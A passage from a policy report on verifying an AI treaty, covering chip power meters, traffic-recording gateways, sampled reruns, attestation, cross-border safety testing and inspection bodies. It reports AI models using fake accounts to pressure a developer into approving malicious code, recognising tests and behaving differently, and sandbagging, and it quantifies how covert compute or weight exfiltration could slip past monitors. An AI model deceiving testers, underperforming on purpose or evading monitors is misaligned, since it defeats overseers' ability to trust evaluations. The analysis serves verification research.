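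Both programs learned from examples of cheating, so they might miss a new disguise that a state invents. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program only on the declared work, so that it would flag anything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

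The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that if the owner secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss later training and give no sign that anything was wrong. The test model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, so nobody knows how well the results would carry over to a frontier model running on thousands of chips.

Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much work a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. Even within the common 16-bit format, it varied twofold depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An owner could do the declared work using little energy,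 let inspectors assume it needed more, and use the difference for undeclared work.

Suppose the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity. The hidden work, as a multiple of that capacity, must stay within two limits:

- Energy: (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 × *h* + 0.26, or about 2.14*h* + 0.26
- Time: 2 × (1 − *h*)

In the energy limit, a declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one uses at least 0.51. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than calculations. The factor of 2 in the time limit allows for hidden work done with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster.

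The limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where both allow hidden work of 1.16 times the chip's capacity. In the worst case, a power meter alone rules out very little. The 1.16 figure is an upper bound, but the researchers constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity.

The bound fell to 0.059 under the assumption that inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions. If the same figure held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could equal that of 5,900 chips running at peak speed. Those chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two days, but would need more than six months to reach 10^26. Power meters can therefore help catch large violations alongside other checks, but they can't enforce a strict cap.

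### Recording the network traffic

Forbidden work is of little use to a cheater who can't get the results out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a data centre without showing it to the inspector. It would work as follows:

1. Every cable to the outside world passes through the gateway, and guards make sure there is no other connection.
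2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's address data where the owner could hide information. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
3. A processor computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and can't be turned back into them. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
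4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. For each one, the owner must supply the original data to a secure facility and show that the declared work produces the same traffic.

Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can use its choice of number to send a message.

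Storage appears affordable. The owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would have to store about 1.26 × 10^18 bytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, because it assumes that each token travels in its own 200-byte package and that nobody compresses the data.

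Nobody has built the gateway yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Faster hardware exists for the individual parts, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar recording devices to monitor trades.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A rerun may not exactly match the original, and the owner could use the permitted differences to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the owner controls every answer and runs the chips at full capacity. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software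 that does this, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Faked hardware failures would leak far less, about 1,000 bits a day. That is too little to transmit a model but enough for a short sentence, which might be all a secret project needs to report an important finding.

The gateway also doesn't show what passes between the servers inside. Inspectors could split the light in the cables connecting them too, but *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya, says it is still unclear whether the signal would be strong enough afterwards and whether manufacturers could make enough of the equipment in time.

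### Rerunning a sample of the work

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold and record its hash. Inspectors would later examine the records from a sample of chips. The developer would have to provide a training history that explained the snapshots, and inspectors would check it on a computer cluster that both sides trusted.

Newer methods are similar. The owner divides the work into segments, logs the model, data and settings used in each, and sends the inspector a hash of every log. The inspector chooses which segments to rerun only after receiving the hashes, because an owner who could predict the choice could be honest in those segments and cheat in the rest. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about their own system in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. In that system,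 an isolated server reruns a random selection of a company's inference to detect theft of its model.

As with missing chips, a small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If inspectors rerun 1 per cent of segments, each falsified segment has a 99 per cent chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of 300 is therefore 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent:

| Falsified segments | Chance of catching at least one |
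|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

A large training run would fill far more segments than this. Suppose each segment covers one hour on a server with eight H100s at half their peak speed. It would contain 8 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP, and a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 69,000 segments. Rerunning one segment in 23,000 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, one extra server could do all the rerunning.

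The arithmetic works only if the cheater has to falsify the logs. An owner that did all the declared work and trained a secret model in the spare time would pass every rerun, so inspectors also need to account for all of the chips' time. If the declared work in a one-hour segment should take 40 minutes, the owner has to explain the other 20. It could blame slow software or a lack of customers, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast the work should run. Cankaya also suggests wiping the chips' memory, which would make it harder to keep a secret model there.

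Reruns rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses exact hashes to check the recorded data but allows a small numerical difference in the results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the differences look like ordinary rounding or suggest that the owner used another model or other settings.

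A stricter test for hidden messages catches more of them but also falsely accuses more honest owners. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a test that inspectors can apply after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. But it failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when they leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. A leak that slow could not smuggle out a large model quickly, but it could still reveal a small secret.

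Developers have also tried rerunning parts of training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns. They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and found that it added very little work for the developer. They aimed to check scientific claims, so their test provides little evidence of how the method would perform against a government. *ReplayAudit* (2026) chooses which segments to rerun partly from measurements taken during training, which could help target suspicious work.

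Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that someone followed a rule without revealing anything else, might one day make reruns unnecessary. Shavit considered them too slow for large training runs, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that they can be made practical. Thirteen technical problems must be solved first.

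Even a clear mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya points out that it could come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or from a mistake in the inspectors' software. A cheater could blame a mismatch on such errors, and a government that treated every error as a breach would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides would need to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on further tests to distinguish a fault from cheating.

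### The jointly verified data centre

Reruns need a place where the owner will send secret data and the inspector will trust the result. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would jointly build, maintain and guard. An owner's data centre would first send the inspector hashes of its code, models and data. The owner would later send the selected data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where a program would confirm that they matched the hashes. Code that both sides had read would then test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result would leave the site.

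The inspector could keep some test questions secret so the owner couldn't prepare for them. Both sides would inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

The owner's chips could produce the hashes using security features that some already have, or network devices could produce them, as in the gateway. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that an attacker would have to defeat two different systems.

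The site would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, which would make it a prime target for spies. Whichever government hosted the site could also seize it if the agreement collapsed. Cankaya would reduce both risks by rerunning the work inside the owner's own monitored facility, on computers with no outside connection. The secrets would never leave, not even in encrypted form. Each side would repeat the security-critical calculations on hardware from its own suppliers, and a difference between the results would reveal a fault or tampering.

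Cankaya's version seems easier for a military or an AI company to accept, but it needs audit equipment and guards at every site, whereas one neutral data centre could serve many.

Neither version exists. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how two parties can inspect shared code before using it on private data. This inspection is an important part of the process, but the demonstration involved parties with no reason to attack one another.

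### Controls built into the chip

A chip could also report what software it is running, through a method called attestation. The maker puts a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about the software. An inspector can check the signature without reading the owner's data. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that similar features could confirm how much compute a training run used.

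Nvidia's H100 already supports a form of attestation, intended to protect cloud customers, but a government with a good laboratory might extract the key it relies on. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review by Ansari, the security features of current AI chips also don't cover work spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training.

Some companies want attestation for their own reasons. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a meeting on AI verification, says that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that proves which model weights produced an answer. Such proof would help a company notice if an employee or intruder had tampered with its model.

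Offline licensing would go further by restricting what a chip can do. Each chip would have an allowance of operations, which it could renew only with a signed code from an authority. One design would put 10,000 small control blocks on each chip, with about 40,000 transistors per block. Together they would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

In another version, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed. That wouldn't enforce a strict cap, because 100,000 slowed H100s would still have the computing power of 1,000 normal ones, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in just over three weeks.

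The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that erases the secrets it holds if anyone opens it. The second processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, said such checks could remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. But supporters have since conceded that fully automatic checks on the device are unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty.

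Ansari's review rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Attestation with existing security features | Near term |
| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Needs research |
| Counting a chip's operations | Needs research |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
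| Off-switch built into a chip | Needs research |
| Approval of each large training run by several governments | Speculative |

The technical mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. Ansari rated the mechanisms using published studies rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

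Ansari thinks laboratory attacks are manageable, because opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical and inspectors only need to find evidence of tampering afterwards. A greater danger is a secret change at the factory that affects every chip. Inspectors might not find it, so a system based only on chips would make each side depend on the other's manufacturers.

### Spying, cost and older chips

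The owner may fear that monitoring equipment will give spies a way in. The gateway limits this risk because the owner can inspect everything it sends out. Hashes can still leak information if they cover too little data. If each hash covered a single token in a standard package, the inspector could hash all 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

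Military work is harder to check, since even the amount of activity at a site may be secret. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less. Checks could also be delayed until the information is less valuable, but a long delay might let a forbidden training run finish before anyone examined it.

Cankaya hopes to keep the total cost of monitoring below 10 per cent of the hardware's cost, and ideally below 1 per cent. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion, so a 1 per cent budget would be $31 million. The hard drives in the high estimate would use up most of that, and guards and audit computers would add to the cost. The 10 per cent target looks more realistic, though compressing the data would reduce storage costs. Governments might accept a much higher cost if they thought the alternative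 was a catastrophe.

Monitoring also has to work with the millions of chips already in use. Power meters and network gateways could be added to existing data centres, and Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work. Progress so far suggests this is optimistic. According to *Fides*, an open-source software prototype of a network recorder, the British engineering firm Amodo Design identified 17 engineering tasks needed for recording traffic and rerunning samples. It rated only four as active, and most of the others as not started or not on track.

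### Who controls the off-switch

Remote shutdown could be abused much more seriously than a meter or a recorder. A government that could refuse to renew licences could cripple another country's data centres during a trade dispute or before a war. It might also use this power against companies or researchers at home. China's concern about hidden controls in Nvidia's location software shows how sensitive even a tracking feature can be.

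Supporters of licensing suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, so that no single one could order it. This doesn't work well with only two parties. If either could stop license renewals, each could shut down the other's chips, but if both had to agree, a cheater could block the shutdown of its own. Bringing in other governments might break the deadlock, but Ansari found no detailed design for sharing control among them.

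An agreement could leave out remote shutdown so that neither country has to give a rival control over its computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear plants but can't switch them off. Power meters, traffic records and reruns could likewise provide evidence of a breach, and governments would decide how to respond. But a country caught cheating could continue more easily than if its chips could be shut down remotely.

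## Whether safety tests can be trusted across borders

Checks on chips can show how much compute went into a model, but not whether the model would help someone make a weapon or would break into computers without being asked. Any plan that lets development continue under certain conditions needs safety tests to find that out. Under an international agreement, a government would also have to accept test results for models from a rival country's companies.

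### What a shared test would need

In a safety test, or evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score what it does. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in software. Others measure behaviour, such as whether the model lies or ignores instructions when that would help it finish a task.

Two honest teams can get different scores for the same model. Anthropic has warned that results can change with the format of a question or the order of the possible answers, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a treaty barred the release of any model that succeeded at a dangerous task in more than 20 per cent of attempts, and one model's true rate was exactly 20 per cent. A team that made 100 attempts would usually get between 12 and 28 per cent, so an American team could fail the model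 and a Chinese team could pass it without either making a mistake. With 10,000 attempts each, both teams would usually get between 19.2 and 20.8 per cent, but only if they used the same questions, settings and scoring.

Testers also need access to more than the public product. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions to see what a model might do in the wrong hands. Foreign inspectors would want the same access, but few companies would let a rival government use a frontier model without its safeguards.

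A company could submit a safer model for testing than the one it uses. Attestation could show that the weights in use match those tested, but the same weights can behave differently with other tools, other instructions or more compute. Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An agreement would therefore have to specify the software around the model and require new tests after major changes.

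Publishing everything about a test would be dangerous. A set of questions about biological weapons is partly a guide to making them, and a developer that obtained the questions could train its model to give the desired answers. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold hazardous data and ways around a model's safeguards. That works among allies, but a rival that couldn't see the questions might suspect that they were too easy. Each side would therefore probably want to run its own secret questions at a jointly verified data centre.

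The tests can also harm outsiders. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after disclosing in August that agents had acted against real people during a cyber test. It resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If an American model escaped from a Chinese test laboratory, or a Chinese model from an American one, the two governments might not agree on whose incident it was.

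### The international network and its exercises

The main body for government testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator.

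The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. The second, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, published in July 2025, was on AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

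UK AISI says these exercises are meant to refine how members test. A treaty would instead need evidence of how often teams from rival governments reach the same verdict on the same model. The network finished its first guide to best practice only in 2026. Much of the guide is about making results comparable, for instance by using the same model settings and scoring criteria. Allies needed nearly two years to write it, so a shared US–Chinese standard could easily take longer.

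The United States isn't on the published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises, although Japan AISI counts ten countries. But American and British testers have worked together directly. In 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between them, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

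As an easier first step, the United States and China could each download the same open Chinese model, run the same tasks and compare scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or wonder whether the other had tested a different one. The comparison would show how much their testing methods differ before a decision about a valuable new model depended on them.

### What each country requires today

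China's binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that such a company may have to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. The rules apparently would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, and Zhao notes that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service.

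China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, addresses dangers that the binding rules don't, such as models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe that training.

The United States has no federal law that requires a safety test before release. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary framework. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement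 sets no common test method and appoints no common auditor. Each company could therefore use a different test and still keep its promise.

State laws go further on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

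Three federal proposals would give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress has passed none of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

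| Rule | Legal force | When someone examines the model | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | Binding | Before and after public launch | Regulators |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | From training onwards | Developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | During training and use | Developer and an outside evaluator |
| Illinois law | Binding | Every year from 2028 | Independent auditor |
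| MONITOR Act | Bill | Before release | Federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | During the company's work | Government evaluators inside the company |

China's regulators already have some of the power that the American bills would create, but they use it mainly at public launch. An agreement covering internal use would require new law in both countries.

### Evaluators inside the company

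Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan to slow development, could see a model before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

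| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

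Anthropic, like Amodei, compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Bank supervision shows that a company can admit outsiders every day and still keep its business secrets. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and set the terms. METR's team is also smaller. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

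Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess or own shares in it. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That may satisfy an American reader, but a Chinese official would see an American nonprofit assessing an American company and would probably want an inspector whom Beijing had helped to choose. However, the more access such an inspector had, the more a rival state could learn about building the next model.

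An evaluator with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a team that held the secrets of several countries' developers would attract much stronger attackers.

### What METR could establish at Anthropic

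On 5 November 2026, METR published its most in-depth study inside an AI company, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedded scheme and was separate from it, but it is the best available test of what such access can achieve.

The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team could also study test scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, staff surveys and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

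METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The main evidence was that an index combining scores from many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

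That is useful knowledge, and nobody outside the company could have obtained it from public models alone. But it is too imprecise to enforce a limit on the speed of progress. If a treaty had limited companies to 1.5 times an earlier rate, Anthropic could have cited one of METR's analyses as evidence that it complied, and a rival government could have cited another as evidence that it hadn't.

The access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company said publicly that AI had accelerated its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from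 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models then in use was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It still warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

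Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply even more strongly to a Chinese inspector. For a treaty, the two governments would need either a way to confirm a finding without seeing the evidence behind it or an evaluator they both trusted.

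Redaction was less of a problem when the subject was less sensitive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents that might act against their developers' wishes, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. An agreement might therefore get more openness about whether models misbehave than about how companies improve them.

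### Models that recognise tests

Even perfect access can't make up for a model that behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

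A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In its own audit, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where a belief that it was in a test shaped a real choice. It found strong enough signs of this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed or by how much. Nobody can correct the test scores without that information.

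The problem affects more than one company. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

A simple example shows the effect on a pass-or-fail rule. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real, but never when it suspects a test. A treaty allows misbehaviour in at most 1 per cent of test cases:

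| Share of test cases in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour that testers measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Fail |
| 43% | 5.7% | Fail |
| 96% | 0.4% | Pass |

The model is equally dangerous in all three rows. Running more tests wouldn't solve the problem. If a model behaved well in 1,000 independent runs, testers could normally be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3 per cent of cases. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs and would have hidden any misbehaviour in them, only the other 40 would be informative, and it could misbehave in as many as 7 per cent of cases outside tests.

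A failed test is still good evidence that something is wrong, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. A treaty could therefore block the release of a system that fails, but shouldn't treat a pass as sufficient proof that a system is safe.

Capability tests are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns that a model might do this to improve its chances of release, to reduce the monitoring it faces, or because people have instructed it to. The last possibility matters most between states, because a government that wanted to get a dangerous model past foreign inspectors could train it to do badly on questions about weapons but answer normally for its own users.

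Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, and Anthropic now bases some on records of real work inside the company. Foreign inspectors would struggle to reproduce these tests because the records are confidential. Tools that read a model's internal activity might reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in its output, but they require access to the model's weights.

Experts can also disagree about what an improvement in test results means. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested and saw better behaviour in newer models. But they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the tests, even though they work together and had no treaty breach to argue over. Washington and Beijing would have much stronger reasons to prefer different explanations.

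### Safety cases and monitoring after release

An alternative to a pass mark is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. A developer might argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain kind of harm, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that months of internal use had revealed no serious incident. Each claim would rest on different evidence, so the argument might still hold if one kind of test proved unreliable. Anthropic intends to maintain parallel lines of argument for this reason.

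Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, and they give outside reviewers reasoning to challenge, which a numerical test score would not. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear. In May, METR (2026) found that another report, on automated research, didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too few respondents and poorly chosen questions.

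But reviewers need honest material. METR said the methods in its first review of this kind, in 2025, wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game them. A state that wanted to cheat could write a persuasive case and leave out the evidence against it. Two governments could also disagree about whether an honest case was good enough. A treaty could narrow the disagreement by listing questions that every case must answer, such as how often the model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does. It would still have to specify who decides when reviewers disagree.

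Monitoring a model in use avoids some of the problems with artificial tests, because the model is doing real work. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to block harmful steps. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats this as one part of oversight, along with audits before release and investigations after an incident. The US–China incident channel could carry warnings from these monitors if each government required its companies to report what they found.

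Monitoring is also getting harder. Models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. The monitoring systems have ordinary weaknesses too. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system and another three attacking OpenAI's, where a researcher from Redwood Research joined them, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

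A treaty could allow a release in stages, first to a small group of customers and then more widely if monitoring found no serious problems. Since nobody can recall published weights, such a rule would probably require much stronger evidence before an open release, which would affect Chinese companies most.

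## Who would run the oversight and how breaches would be answered

Chip registries, power meters and safety tests produce evidence, but someone has to decide whether it shows a breach and what to do next. Different proposals give this job to the United States and China alone, to a club of countries that make AI chips, or to an agency open to every state. The most important difference is who can order or block an inspection.

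### Two countries, a chip club or every state

The council in MIRI's draft agreement starts with only the United States and China. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, each country runs its own verification programme using its intelligence agencies, and the technical body shares everything it learns with both countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

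This arrangement suits two governments that don't trust anyone else to judge them. But each can veto a short-notice challenge inspection of its own sites, so the draft is weaker against the two countries most able to build a dangerous model than against others.

A club of chip-producing states would enforce its rules by withholding exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring countries without approved rules for frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Such a club could start small, because a few countries control the main steps in making these chips. It would have great power over a country that buys all its chips, but less over China, which makes some of its own. China would also probably see the club as export controls under another name. The members would still need a way to check one another.

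*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out the universal design. All parties meet at least once a year, with one vote each. A council of 15 can approve a challenge inspection with eight votes, and no member has a veto. This would prevent China or the United States from blocking an inspection of itself, but both would have to accept that eight other governments could send inspectors into their most sensitive data centres.

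### What nuclear, chemical and test-ban inspectors can do

Most proposals for an agency borrow from three existing bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Their powers to investigate a suspicion differ:

| Body | What it checks | Who can trigger a special visit | Who can block it |
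|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | The agency | The state, by refusing entry |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons and chemical plants | Any member state | Three-quarters of a 41-member council, within 12 hours |
| CTBTO | Signs of nuclear explosions | Any member state, once the treaty is in force | The council, unless 30 of its 51 members approve |

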